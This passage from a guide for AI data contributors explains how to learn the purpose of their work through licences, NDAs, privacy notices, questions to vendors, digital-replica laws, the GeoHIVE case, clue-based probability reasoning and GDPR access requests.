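| Identifying people by their voices | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Sale to a defence contractor that is building a speech recogniser | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Training a new caption system in year five | Not allowed | Allowed |
| A synthetic voice that sounds like the contributor | Not allowed | Allowed by the wording, though state law may override it |
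| A blended voice in which nobody could recognise her | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Crowd noise in a film made without AI | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The two versions are very different offers, even though both pay $60. A contributor can reasonably price a job by the widest use the licence allows, whatever the advert suggests, because the contract permits the client to use the data that way.

### The NDA and the privacy notice

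An NDA can make it harder to learn the purpose later, so a contributor should read what it covers and when it takes effect. In *Stop AI Stealing the Show* (2023), a report by the British performers' union Equity, one performer complained of "being made to sign NDAs without any knowledge of what the job entails". Another learned only after signing that the production could reuse their body scan in media related to the film.

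Outlier's *Community Guidelines* forbid contributors to reveal who the customers are, discuss projects outside approved channels, or share task instructions and screenshots, even with one another. Contributors also may not keep records of project material outside the platform. These rules can be a reasonable way to protect a client's unreleased product, but a contributor who becomes suspicious halfway through a project cannot compare notes with a colleague or save the evidence without breaking them. Before signing any NDA, she should check whether it lets her speak to a lawyer or a regulator, and ask for that exception in writing if the wording is unclear.

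The privacy notice covers personal data, including recordings of a voice or face. It should state who receives the data, for what purposes, and how long the company keeps it. Scale's notice refers to its clients only as "Customers" and reserves the right to use people's information to develop and test improvements to its own and its customers' products, which rules out almost no use. According to the notice, voice and face data may fall under a separate written agreement, sometimes between the contributor and the customer. A contributor who receives such an agreement should first check who the parties are, because it may be the only document that names the client.

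Companies sometimes describe their practices more narrowly in public statements than in their privacy notices. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale responded to noyb's complaints by stating that it does not use contributors' personal data to train customers' models. This fits the privacy notice best if Scale meant data from identity checks and monitoring, not the recordings that people deliver as their work. Before relying on such a statement, a contributor should ask the company to confirm that it covers her project.

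### Five questions to send

The advert and the contract will usually leave some of the purpose unexplained. A contributor can send the vendor these questions in a single message, preferably by email, so that she keeps the answers if she loses access to the platform:

1. Which organisation will receive my work? If you cannot name it, what kind of organisation is it, and is it or any other recipient a military, police or intelligence body?
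2. What product or activity will the work be used for, and did the client tell you this or are you assuming it?
3. Will anyone use my work to train a model, to test one, or both, and could they use it to imitate my voice, face or writing?
4. Can the client sell it, share it or use it for something else later, and for how long?
5. If any of these answers changes, will you tell me and get my agreement first?

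The second question is how the vendor knows, because a recruiter may be guessing, as in the invented "fitness apps" job. The third separates training from testing because an expert may agree only to testing.

The contributor can compare a clear answer with the licence. If the vendor writes "captions for recorded video" and the contract allows any use connected with AI, she should ask the vendor to put the answer into the contract. Many contracts have a clause replacing everything the two sides wrote earlier, so a helpful email might not count. A clear answer can be false, but a written one may still support a contract claim, as Lovo's messages to Lehrman did.

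A refusal, such as "our client does not allow us to say", means that somebody knows what the data is for and has chosen not to tell. It is weak evidence of a harmful purpose, since companies keep ordinary products secret too. The contributor can ask the vendor to rule out particular uses, for example surveillance, weapons or voice cloning, without naming the client. A vendor that can rule them out has little reason not to, so if it refuses, she should assume they are possible. "We don't know" is different, because the vendor may be willing to ask the client. A vendor that never asks cannot promise anything about the end use.

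A vague answer, such as "to improve AI" or "for research purposes", is the hardest to interpret. The person replying may know nothing more, may be following a script, or may be avoiding the question. A narrower follow-up question, such as "Does research include products that the client sells?", usually helps. If the second reply is also vague, or none comes, the contributor has only the licence to go by and shouldn't take the vagueness as a sign that the purpose is harmless.

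### Keeping the advert, the messages and the terms

Before accepting a job, while most of the documents are still public, a contributor should save dated copies of the advert, terms of use, licence, NDA and privacy notice, along with every message about the job. Companies take adverts down and replace their terms, and an updated web page seldom shows the old text. Some content moderators in Kenya and Nigeria had to recover their contracts and NDAs later.

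Once work has begun, rules like Outlier's limit what a contributor can keep. Screenshots of tasks would break these rules, and a private log of what the tasks contained might too. Monitoring adds to the risk. Popular AI reports that on some projects Outlier can take a screenshot of a contributor's screen about once a minute, and that the images can include other open tabs. Someone who thinks she has found serious wrongdoing should get legal advice before copying project material. Adverts and terms she saved before signing up are much less likely to cause trouble.

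According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026), the site closed permanently on 30 September 2026, and workers can see their transaction history only until 28 January 2027.

### Laws on digital replicas

Contributors who record their voices or faces have some legal protection against open-ended contracts. Under California's *Labor Code section 927*, a company cannot enforce a term that lets it create a new performance with someone's digital replica if the replica does work the person would otherwise have done in person and the contract lacks a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. This protection does not apply if the person had a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the terms clearly stated in a signed or initialled document, or a union whose collective agreement covers replicas. The conditions in the New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation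 and use of digital replicas* (2025) are almost the same. Illinois passed equivalent protections in July 2024, according to SAG-AFTRA, the American union of actors and broadcasters.

Neither California nor New York defines "reasonably specific". SAG-AFTRA uses the same phrase in its contracts, and its *A.I. Consent* tells members the union is confident that an arbitrator would require a specific description. For a television series, the producer has to identify each episode that will use the replica and describe the use. A court might be less demanding. It would probably accept "the voice of the menus in one company's car radios" but not "AI voice products".

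If the reader of the 500 sentences had signed the broad clause, "any purpose connected with artificial intelligence" would almost certainly be too vague to permit a clone of her voice. She also had no lawyer or union. The condition about replaced work is harder to meet. A professional narrator can show that the clone does jobs she would have taken, but someone who has never earned money from her voice may struggle to do so. These laws affect only replicas, so the vendor could still train a speech recogniser on the recordings. A blended voice that nobody recognises would not count as a replica in either state.

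Both laws guard against vague permission but don't prevent harmful uses, so a company can still use a clone for something the contributor dislikes if it described that use and she signed. A vague description is also enough if the use fits the contract and the basic character of the original recording, which would probably let a producer correct a mispronounced word in an advert. California's law covers only replicas that are highly realistic and readily identifiable as the person. New York's covers only those an ordinary listener couldn't readily tell from the real voice, so a clone that sounds like someone but is obviously synthetic might not qualify there.

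California's law can also cover older contracts, because it applies to new performances fixed on or after 1 January 2025 and sets no such date for the contract. An actor who signed an open-ended agreement like Marston's in 2005 might therefore be able to challenge a clip that a company generates today, if California law governs the agreement. A successful challenge would only remove the company's permission. To get money or have the voice withdrawn, the actor would still need a separate claim, such as the New York publicity claim that survived against Lovo.

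### Model clauses

Performers' organisations have written clauses that contributors can copy or adapt. The most useful for someone working without a union is NAVA's *Artificial Intelligence Rider* (2026), a one-page addition to a contract that overrides any conflicting wording in it. The client agrees to use the recordings only for the purposes in the original contract, and not to clone the voice or make a blended one, even if nobody could recognise the actor in the result. The client also agrees not to sell the files for AI use without the actor's knowledge and consent. In its notes to the 2023 version, NAVA explains that the rider is unnecessary if the contract already deals with AI, and that clients can negotiate the wording.

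The rider suits an actor recording an audiobook or an advert. Someone reading sentences to train a speech recogniser would need to change it, because it bans AI training. She would need to permit that one kind of training and keep the other bans, as the narrow clause does. She would also need the main contract to state a precise purpose, because a promise to stay within the contract's purposes adds very little if they include "any AI research".

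SAG-AFTRA's *Commercials Contract Digital Replica Rider* (2026) records the purpose in a table. For each planned use of a replica in advertising, the producer enters the agency, the producer, the product and a reasonably specific description. If the table is blank, the producer can do only what the union contract treats as long-standing industry practice, and any change needs the performer's signature. Performers can also tick a box to request a copy of every commercial made with their replica, so they can check how the producer has used it. A labeller or chatbot rater could ask a vendor for a similar one-row table.

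Other clauses deal with timing and money. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Interactive* explains that, under the union's video-game terms, an employer must tell a performer about a planned replica at the audition or job offer, whichever comes first, and cannot collect consent to future uses when it first hires someone. ACTRA Toronto's *AI Best Practices Guide* (2025) tells Canadian performers that producers must explain exactly how they will use a replica and for how long. *Protecting performers’ image and work from unauthorised AI use*, from the Australian union MEAA, advises against any agreement "in perpetuity" and points to the three-year limits in the union's standard contracts for streaming and television commercials. Casting Networks' *How To Spot AI Casting Scams And Protect Your Likeness* recommends separate payment for AI training. Euronews (2023) reported that Equity offers its members a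 template contract and takedown notice.

### What platforms require clients to tell contributors

Platforms can require clients to disclose a purpose, but their rules differ widely. Prolific hosts academic studies and AI work, such as image labelling and rating chatbots' replies (Banks, 2025, *Data annotation jobs that make a difference on Prolific*). Prolific's *Can I run studies that deceive participants?* allows researchers to give a false purpose when the study's method needs it. They may invite only people who have said in advance that they are comfortable with deceptive studies, and must explain the true purpose at the end. Participants cannot see that a study has this filter, so anyone who wants to avoid false purposes should not opt in to deceptive studies.

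Prolific counts intentionally withholding a purpose as deception, so its definition is wider than the usual academic one. On a plain reading, an AI company that deliberately hid the purpose of its rating task would have to use the filter and debrief everyone, and commercial secrecy would not be a good enough reason. But the rule depends on clients recognising their own silence as deception, and a company used to anonymous data work may not.

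Mechanical Turk's written rules, which ended when the site closed, were stricter. Clients had to describe their tasks accurately, and Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* required them to tell workers what data they collected from them and how they would use it. It is unclear whether "data from workers" meant every label or only personal information. Amazon also disclaimed any responsibility for screening clients or settling disputes, so workers mostly had to rely on reporting a task afterwards.

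Voice123, a marketplace for voice actors, has rules aimed at the problem Lehrman and Sage faced. Clients who post AI voice jobs must confirm their identity, be open about the contract they will ask actors to sign, and label the posting clearly. Voice123's *Can I post a Text-To-Speech (TTS) or AI Voice project?* also requires these clients to have a verified corporate email address, and requires the company's executives to approve any project that asks for rights in perpetuity. Lovo's anonymous accounts would have struggled to pass these checks if it had described the job as AI voice work. But a client that lies about the job from the start, as the actors say Lovo did, would not trigger them.

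### When a contributor cannot refuse

Asking questions and negotiating terms are easier for someone with other offers. University of Waterloo's *Use of crowdsourcing services and other online panels* cites research finding that crowdworkers can turn a task down but have little control over its scope or pay. Popular AI explains, for example, that Outlier contributors can refuse screen monitoring and stay on the platform, but cannot then start or continue paid sessions on projects that require it. A vendor with hundreds of thousands of contributors has little reason to negotiate a licence with one of them, and a person who sends five questions may lose the job to someone who sent none.

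Union members can sometimes avoid that choice. NAVA advises actors who find AI wording in a SAG-AFTRA contract to take the job and report the clause, because the union can have it removed afterwards. Most people who label data or rate chatbots have no union to report to, and their platforms have no equivalent of ACTRA Toronto's principle that a performer should never lose a role for refusing a replica.

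A contributor who needs the money can still be selective about what she gives up. Labelling data for a vague purpose may be a tolerable risk, but a voice recording or face scan under a perpetual licence could be used for years, so if she can refuse only one job, it should be that one. If she can't refuse it, she can at least ask whether her data will be used for cloning, and save the advert and the terms before she signs. Saving them is free, and she doesn't have to tell the vendor.

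## Working out the purpose from the tasks themselves

A contributor who could not learn the purpose before starting can still learn something about it from the tasks, which show what the client wants a model to recognise. Someone who does them for months may notice when that changes. Krystal Kauffman gives an unusually full account of how this happens in her essay on Appen's military work, which also describes her own years on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

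### The GeoHIVE tasks

Kauffman joined Mechanical Turk in 2015 while recovering from health problems. She had trained in geology, so she was pleased when a client called GeoHIVE began posting satellite and aerial images. From late 2016 she marked nesting cranes, whales and Galápagos tortoises. In other tasks she looked for solar panels in plainly American neighbourhoods. She looked forward to the work and felt that it did some good.

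Several years after GeoHIVE's first tasks appeared, Kauffman opened one that asked her to mark border crossings. The examples showed footpaths and lone tyre tracks over sand with low, sparse shrubs. GeoHIVE did not name the region or give a reason for the task. A set of 10 to 15 images paid between 25 and 65 cents. Kauffman finished a few sets but kept feeling that someone would use her marks to catch people, so she stopped. She and other workers then looked into the client. GeoHIVE belonged to Maxar Intelligence, a satellite imagery company now called Vantor. Maxar had contracts from 2019 and 2020 with the US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, and in 2022 it signed a $202 million contract to serve nine government agencies.

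The search showed who ran GeoHIVE and that the owner sold to defence and border agencies, but not which customer had ordered the border task, where the desert was, or what anyone did with the marks. Kauffman acknowledges that she may have contributed to a good project. The owner's contracts are also weak evidence about any single task, because GeoHIVE had many customers. *The Rise of the Hive*, a Maxar blog post from August 2019, counts more than 700 campaigns and names as customers the Defense Department, the Canadian Wildlife Service and Parks Canada. Either of the two Canadian agencies could have ordered the crane task.

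Maxar's 2018 post *The Power of a Human Network* describes a campaign that closely resembles the border task. Maxar asked the GeoHIVE crowd to tag every road and tyre track that crossed from Algeria into Tunisia, Libya or Mali, for a customer that wanted to identify smuggling and human trafficking. In under three hours the crowd found 2,315 tyre tracks and five paved roads. This may be the campaign Kauffman worked on, but GeoHIVE could have run others like it, and Maxar does not mention footpaths. If it was the same one, she was right to suspect a security purpose. The customer's stated aim was to find smugglers and traffickers, but a map of desert tracks would also help a government find migrants.

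GeoHIVE's interest in government work was public before Kauffman began. Maxar announced the launch in *Curious About the Buzz Over Crowdsourcing*, where it sought US citizens for paid work and gave the aim as helping the US government and its allies "protect our national security interests". GovConWire reported the launch in October 2015 in *Tony Frazier DigitalGlobe Taps Into Crowdsourced GEOINT With GeoHIVE Community*. Kauffman would have learned more about the customers from a search in 2016 than she did from several years of tasks, but she felt no reason to search while she was counting whales. Nothing in her account suggests that anyone gave workers a false purpose, so this is a case of incomplete disclosure.

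### Clues and their innocent explanations

*Target categories*, the things a client asks contributors to find, are the most direct clue to its purpose. A request to mark tracks across a border suggests a security customer. Airbus' *Automated Monitoring of Vehicle Activity at National Border* describes one such customer, a government agency that wanted to know which tracks vehicles were using along a remote desert frontier. But people who want to protect migrants also study border terrain. GIJN describes how a researcher, Chambers, mapped the dangers of crossing the Sonoran Desert after tighter US border controls had pushed migrants onto hotter and more rugged routes. An aid group deciding where to leave water could also want footpaths marked.

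Harmless targets do not prove a harmless purpose either. *Functional Map of the World* (Christie, Fendley and colleagues, 2017) describes a dataset for which 642 GeoHIVE users spent about 2,800 hours labelling places in satellite images. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded the project. The dataset's 62 categories included barns, zoos and solar farms as well as prisons, border checkpoints and military facilities. A user who spent an afternoon confirming barns could not have learned from those tasks that an intelligence agency was funding the work.

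A defence client may want data for something other than a weapon. Staff of the Pentagon's innovation unit and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US military and intelligence services, helped build a public dataset of a million labelled objects. *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) lists census mapping and disaster response among the dataset's possible uses. The labels distinguish eight kinds of truck, as well as aircraft and ships. A model that can count trucks in a flooded town can also count them at an army base, so the labels are consistent with both uses.

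A change in instructions alarmed Kauffman. On a platform with many customers, though, new targets may only mean that a different customer's campaign has begun. In that case, the years of wildlife tasks didn't show whether the border task was harmless or suspect. In a single long project, a client may add a category because its model keeps missing it. For example, a carmaker might suddenly ask for examples of people lying in the road, which would look sinister to contributors who didn't know the reason.

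*Location and sensor type* can narrow down where the data comes from. Contributors may recognise buildings, plants or shop signs, as Fatma, in Sofia, thought she recognised Syrian architecture. The camera's height and angle may suggest a drone, a doorway or a car. A troubling location may have an innocent explanation, such as a client wanting pictures from everywhere. The dataset that Christie and colleagues built covers 207 countries and territories, with 1,224 image sequences from Syria and 1,190 from Belgium. An intelligence organisation funded that dataset, but civilian developers also need varied scenery. Drone pictures of ruined buildings may show storm damage rather than war damage. After Hurricane Michael in 2018, Maxar had the GeoHIVE crowd assess 7,167 buildings in Florida, using images from the US weather and ocean agency's drones.

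*Unusual languages or dialects* can lead contributors to wonder who would pay for the data, as Somali transcribers at Appen did. In a case Miceli describes, the customer was Germany's asylum office, which analyses applicants' dialects to help determine where they come from. Contributors recruited through the platform Clickworker supplied voice samples for the system. The ordinary explanation is that speech recognisers work badly on dialects they have not been trained on, so a developer that wants more users needs more dialects. The labels requested can help contributors tell these purposes apart, since a captioning system needs the words, while a system that checks origins needs a record of where each speaker grew up. However, a developer may also collect speakers' home regions to balance its data.

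Rating guidelines can reveal a lot about the product, because raters need to know what a good answer looks like. Guidelines that penalise any mention of a rival bank suggest a bank's chatbot. Guidelines for judging whether a speaker sounds evasive might be for a product used by police or insurers, but they might also be for one that coaches people for job interviews. Guidelines can also mislead if the vendor reused text from an earlier project or named a product only as an example. Even accurate guidelines describe only the product the client has in mind now, and the client may later use the same ratings to build something else.

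Project code names are usually worthless as clues to a project's purpose, because companies choose them to conceal it. An alarming name like "Sentinel" may have come from a random list. Code names are more useful for telling whether two contributors are on the same project.

*Eligibility rules* limit who may take a job. GeoHIVE's original call for US citizens was a good clue to its purpose, since security agencies often restrict who handles their data. A residence rule is a weaker clue, because it may reflect tax and payment arrangements or a need for people who recognise American road signs. Recruiting only native speakers of one language usually has an obvious practical reason.

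### How much a clue should change one's mind

The more common a clue is in jobs with the suspected purpose than in other jobs, the stronger the evidence it provides. The likelihood that a job has that purpose also depends on how common such jobs are to begin with.

Suppose a platform has posted 2,000 satellite-image jobs, of which 100 (5%) are military. A certain clue appears in 80% of the military jobs and 10% of the others, so it turns up in 80 military jobs and 190 others. The clue therefore raises the probability that a job is military from 5% to about 30% (80 of 270). The job is still more likely to be something else, because there are so many more non-military jobs.

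Now suppose the contributor notices a second clue that is equally strong and independent of the first, meaning that among military jobs, and among the others, seeing one clue does not change the chance of seeing the other. The second clue will appear in 64 of the 80 military jobs and 19 of the 190 others, so the probability that the job is military is now 64 out of 83, or about 77%.

The same calculation works with odds. The starting odds are 100 to 1,900, or 1 to 19. Each clue multiplies the first number by eight, giving 8 to 19 and then 64 to 19.

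Clues are rarely independent, because one decision by the client can produce several of them. A client that wants footpaths near remote borders will mostly send pictures of empty land, whatever it plans to do with them. A contributor who counts the footpaths and the desert as separate clues is largely counting the same thing twice. Suppose that, among jobs with the footpath clue, 90% of the military ones and 60% of the others show a desert. That leaves 72 military jobs and 114 others, so the desert raises the probability that a job is military only from 30% to 39%.

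The starting figure matters just as much, and it is usually a guess. The table repeats the calculation for three starting figures, all illustrative.

| Share of jobs that are military | After one clue | After a second, independent clue | After a second clue that mostly repeats the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 39% | 11% |
| 5% | 30% | 77% | 39% |
| 20% | 67% | 94% | 75% |

A contributor can seldom find out which row applies. Maxar wrote that most of GeoHIVE's first 500 campaigns served the US government, commercial clients, machine-learning datasets and its own mapping products, but that statement gives no separate figure for military work. The factor of eight is also a guess, since nobody publishes how often ordinary clients ask for footpaths.

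Information about the vendor can improve the starting figure. For instance, public contract databases may show that the owner sells to armed forces. Kauffman's discovery of the defence contracts should have made her more suspicious of all GeoHIVE tasks, including the solar panel task. Someone who has raised the starting figure because of such contracts should not count them again as a clue about a particular task.

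Contributors also tend to remember odd jobs and forget ordinary ones. If a clue appears in 10% of innocent jobs, a person who does 50 innocent jobs should expect to see it about five times. Several clues in one project would be more alarming, provided they did not all follow from the same instruction.

How sure a contributor needs to be depends on what she plans to do. Kauffman gave up a task worth less than a dollar a set, and for someone strongly opposed to military work, a 30% chance that a task is military is reason enough to give it up. The decision is harder for someone who would lose a month's income. Publicly accusing a named company of using her work for a weapon requires much better evidence, since even a 77% chance of being right leaves nearly one chance in four that the accusation is false.

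### How well people guess

There seems to be no published test of how well data workers can guess a client or an end use. Social scientists have studied a similar question, whether participants can guess a study's purpose, because they worry that those who do will behave as the researcher hopes. Their results suggest that people who go only by the task often guess wrong.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known experiments with more than 12,000 people recruited through Mechanical Turk and the survey company Qualtrics. Afterwards they asked participants to pick the hypothesis from a list of six or seven. Of those told nothing about it, 33% chose correctly, about twice the rate expected from random guessing. In the first survey, a hint added only five or six percentage points. Stating the hypothesis outright added 14 to 19 points, and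 many people still chose wrongly.

Experience with online tasks may not help people much in working out a study's purpose. For *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) recruited people who had completed more than 500 tasks on Prolific. In one experiment, participants saw very brief flashes of a politician's face and rated how warmly they felt towards people who shared their politics. The researchers described the images truthfully but did not mention that they were studying whether participants respond to a researcher's expectations. They told one group to expect no effect and later asked its members to choose the study's purpose from nine options. Of the 244 people asked, 30 (12.3%) chose correctly, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing.

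People may also be reluctant to admit they don't know. In *A fragile effect*, a study of how thinking about personal events affects willingness to wait for money, 82 participants answered a question about what the study had predicted. Only 15% identified the predicted effect and 39% described the predictions wrongly, but just one person said they did not know.

Contributors might guess a task's purpose better or worse than the participants in these experiments did. The participants spent a few minutes on a study and had little reason to care what it was for, whereas Kauffman had scientific training, years of experience with GeoHIVE tasks and a strong motive. It is probably also easier to recognise a broad area such as border security than an exact hypothesis. But some participants chose from a list that included the right answer, and a contributor wondering about a client has no such list.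 A hunch like Kauffman's is a good reason to look up the owner, as she did, but it is a poor replacement for that check.

### Comparing notes with other workers

One worker on a project may see only footpaths while another sees watchtowers and a third can read the shop signs, so together they may learn what none of them could alone. Mechanical Turk workers compared jobs on Reddit and on their own sites. Kauffman and at least one other worker on GeoHIVE tried to find out who owned it. Kauffman later became lead organiser of Turkopticon, a Mechanical Turk workers' group, according to *Krystal Kauffman*, her profile at DAIR, the research institute where she now works.

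Pooling helps only if people contribute different observations. If 20 workers report the same strange instruction, they confirm that it wasn't one person's mistake, but they still have only one clue. A rumour that 20 people repeat may have started with a single guess. Workers can reduce this risk by writing down what they saw before they read anyone else's theory, and by keeping observations separate from conclusions. "The examples showed tyre tracks in sand, from March" is more useful than "it's for the border police". Ordinary details are worth reporting too, because a colleague who has been marking flooded roads on the same project may have a better explanation for the tracks.

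NDAs stop workers from sharing much of what they observe about their tasks. Gruber (2023) quotes the journalist Josh Dzieza, who found that companies repeatedly warned annotators not to discuss their jobs even with friends and co-workers. Most of the workers he spoke to asked for pseudonyms because they feared losing their accounts. Above all, he added, the division of labour left them with too little information to reveal much. He told NPR Illinois (2023) that the companies want secrecy because annotators see at ground level how the companies train their systems. That view would also make pooled observations valuable to the workers.

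Some workers have spoken out anyway when they could tell from the images where the data came from. Miceli notes that in 2022, Venezuelan data workers reported anonymously that Roomba robot vacuums were taking pictures inside people's homes and that human workers were viewing them. Anonymity gives limited protection if only a few people worked on the project, because the vendor can check who saw a particular image.

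Contributors can usually share information that was never confidential, such as a public advert, the name of the vendor's owner or a newspaper report about its customers. Such information would have been enough for the GeoHIVE workers to find the owner's government business. Sharing task descriptions and screenshots is riskier, even in a private group, though whether a court would enforce an NDA against it depends on the country.

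A workers' association can put a question to a vendor on behalf of all its members, so that the vendor does not learn who is suspicious. It can also keep a record of public adverts and owners that outlasts any one member's account. The Data Labelers Association in Kenya is campaigning against what Koebler calls "draconian" NDAs, along with low pay and poor mental health care. Its secretary general is Michael Geoffrey Asia, the former chat operator. In February 2026 it held one of its largest events, in a Nairobi park, to sign up members and help them tell their stories. Until the NDAs change, members take a risk whenever they describe a task to the association.

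Kauffman would rather workers did not have to guess. Platforms already ask them which devices they own and what music they like, and use the answers to decide which tasks to show them. She proposes adding a box that workers could tick to avoid weapons and surveillance projects. The platform could do this without naming a client or explaining a classified project, but it would have to find out which projects to exclude.

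## Making companies and public records answer

The GeoHIVE workers learned more by looking up who owned the site than by studying its tasks. Some contributors also have the right, under the EU's main law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), to send a company an access request, a formal demand for the data it holds about them and an account of how it uses that data. The request is free, needs no lawyer and goes only to the company, so sending one should not breach an NDA. Public records are less likely to mention a particular job, but anyone in any country can search them.

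### What a company has to disclose

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a contributor can ask for a copy of her data, the purposes for which the company uses it, who has received it and how long the company will keep it. If the company got the data from someone else, it must give the source. She can also ask about automated decisions that significantly affect her, such as suspending her account. The company has one month to reply and can take two more if the request is complex. The Court of Justice of the EU held in May 2023 that a copy means a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data, so a company cannot just list the kinds of data it holds.

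The purposes a company states may help a contributor less than she hopes, because the company has to account only for its own. A vendor can truthfully reply that it used her recordings to fill a client's order. Knowing who received the recordings is more useful, because she can then send the client a request too.

Article 15 mentions "recipients or categories of recipient", and a vendor would usually rather give categories. The Court of Justice ruled on this in January 2023, in a case against Austria's postal company, Österreichische Post. When a man asked who had received his data, the company listed groups such as advertisers, IT companies, charities and political parties. The Court held that a company must name the actual recipients unless it cannot identify them or can show that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. If a contributor in the EU asked Scale who had received her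 data, answering "Customers", as its privacy notice does, would not be enough.

A ruling of September 2025 weakens one argument a vendor might make, that the client received no personal data because the vendor removed the contributor's name before delivery. The EU body that deals with failing banks had collected comments from shareholders and creditors and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte under code numbers, without telling people that Deloitte would receive them. The Court accepted that the coded comments might not be personal data for Deloitte, but the duty to disclose recipients depended on the position of the body that collected the comments, which could still link them to people. This reasoning fits access requests well, though a court would have to extend it to them, because the case concerned the notice owed when data is collected, under a parallel law for EU institutions.

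Confidentiality is a harder objection. The copy of the data must not harm other people's rights, including their trade secrets, though under the regulation's preamble a company should not use this as a reason to refuse all information. In February 2025, in a case about a firm that would not explain its automated credit scoring, the Court held that a company relying on trade secrets must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against those of the person requesting it. The Court does not seem to have considered whether the identity of an AI client can be a trade secret.

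The UK kept an almost identical access right after leaving the EU, but contributors elsewhere have weaker or less certain rights. California's privacy law, for example, lets workers at larger businesses get a copy of their data but learn only the categories of third parties that received it.

### Whether labels and ratings count

An access request covers only personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable person. A recording of someone's voice or face clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a label on a photograph does, and the closest ruling is about an exam. Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, failed an open-book exam, and the professional body refused his request for his script. In December 2017 the Court of Justice held that his answers were personal data because they reflected his knowledge and way of thinking, the body had collected them to judge his ability,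 and the result could affect his career. The examiner's comments were also his personal data, but the exam questions were not.

A vendor that checks a contributor's labels against known answers, scores her accuracy and then decides whether to give her more work is treating the labels rather like exam answers. The vendor could respond that Nowak's exam was meant to judge him, while a label is mainly meant to describe a picture. I expect a regulator to side with the contributor as long as the vendor keeps her labels linked to her account, because they then affect her pay and her access to work. Scale AI's notice for Outlier defines personal information as any information that relates to an identifiable living person.

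The case for treating ratings as the contributor's personal data is stronger. In the Deloitte case the Court held that a personal opinion, as an expression of someone's thinking, is necessarily closely linked to its author. A contributor who marks the answer she prefers is giving an opinion, while marking the answer with fewer factual errors is closer to labelling photographs.

| What the contributor supplied or saw | Is it her personal data? |
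|---|---|
| Recordings of her voice, face or movements | Yes, while the company can identify her |
| Ratings of the answers she prefers | Very probably |
| Expert problems with worked solutions | Probably, by analogy with exam answers |
| Factual labels linked to her account | Arguably, if the vendor uses them to assess her |
| Labels that nobody can link to her any more | No |
| The images, prompts and instructions she worked from | No, unless they are about her |

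The last row limits what she can learn, because the instructions are often the best description of the product. A request for her own ratings may still return the answers she rated if the ratings make no sense without them.

She should ask early, because vendors delete data. According to Popular AI, Scale says that it erases ordinary screen captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and may keep screen video for 90 days. Verification data can remain for up to two years after a contributor's last contact with the company. The request itself can be short:

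> Under Article 15 of the GDPR, please confirm whether you hold personal data about me and send me a copy, including my recordings, labels, ratings, quality scores and monitoring records. Please state the purposes for which you have used each of these. Please also name every organisation that has received any of them, including your clients, rather than listing categories of recipient. If you cannot name a recipient, please explain why.

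### Five moderators test the right

*Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) describes access requests sent by five former content moderators, who took part as co-researchers. Three in Kenya had worked for Teleperformance, a Paris-based outsourcing company, and two in Nigeria had worked for Sama, which is based in San Francisco and has offices in the Netherlands. The moderators mainly wanted to recover contracts and NDAs that the companies had never given them. The researchers believe that no worker had previously sent an access request to a company of this kind.

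The moderators first searched the companies' websites for how to request their data. Sama gave an email address for its data protection officer. Teleperformance made them use an online form with preset options, which did not let them request access to their data and a copy in a reusable format at the same time. It replied from a no-reply address, and in one case it sent a link to a new form that did not work.

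Each moderator then listed the data they remembered the company collecting during a normal working day. With help from the data protection officer of PersonalData.IO, a Swiss organisation, they turned these lists into personal requests and wrote tutorials for other workers as they went. They first asked only whether the company held any data about them. Once it confirmed that it did, they sent a longer request naming the categories they wanted. Both companies at first refused, saying that Kenyan law applied, but relented at least partly when the moderators pointed to the companies' European operations.

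When the companies withheld data, the moderators followed up as many as three times, invoking their fundamental rights in the last message. The process lasted from November 2024 to March 2025. Only one of the five, a former Sama worker, got more information by following up. The worker's NDA had arrived without its second page, which contained clauses 4 to 11 of 17, and the worker received the complete version after another request.

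Sama returned much more data than Teleperformance. It sent both of its workers folders of personal details, employment records, contracts and background checks. One also received police and birth certificates, and the other received more training records. Teleperformance first sent one worker only its data retention policy. It later gave all three of its workers a link to their payslips, but two no longer had a login and the third could not download the files. Three of the five workers eventually received employment contracts, and a fourth received an appointment letter. The two Sama workers also received their NDAs. The fifth worker got no contract, and Teleperformance told this worker that it deletes records such as performance reviews and attendance 12 or 20 months after an employee leaves the system.

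The documents show how a person could start the job without knowing what it was. Teleperformance hired one worker as a "Swahili customer representative grade A" and, as the worker recalled, told them orally that they would only translate text. The actual job was moderating content and training new staff, which exposed the worker to potentially traumatic material. If so, the company misdescribed the work itself, and not just its purpose. Sama used the title "Content Moderator" in an offer letter and an extension contract but not in the main contract. One Sama document described the job as helping "our community" and mentioned "reports of potentially abusive content" without using the words "content moderation".

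Tighanimine and colleagues do not report finding a client's name in any of the files. The code "GPL8" appears in the titles of Sama's contract extensions and an induction programme, without an explanation of whether it means a client, a project or something else. They also do not report what any client did with the moderators' decisions, which could have been used to train automatic filters as well as to remove posts. The files included records of the companies' data processors, firms that handle data on their behalf, but the researchers left these out of the article. The study shows that an access request can recover a contract. It was about working conditions, and moderators often know whose platform they work on, so it did not test whether a request can force a vendor to name a client.

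The study also leaves unsettled how far the GDPR applies outside the EU. Tighanimine and colleagues argue that it covers any organisation whose personal data flows into or out of the EU, wherever the people concerned live. The regulation's text is narrower, covering processing connected with the activities of an establishment in the EU and some processing by outside companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor them there. Teleperformance's Paris headquarters gives the Kenyan workers a reasonable argument that the GDPR applies to them, but the companies' partial replies don't settle the question as a court ruling would. A labeller in Nairobi whose vendor has no European office would probably have to rely on Kenyan law.

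The recovered NDAs cover almost any information about Sama's operations, last for five years after the job ends and allow the company to seek court orders against workers. A contributor who obtains documents through an access request should therefore get legal advice before publishing them.

### The complaints against Scale AI

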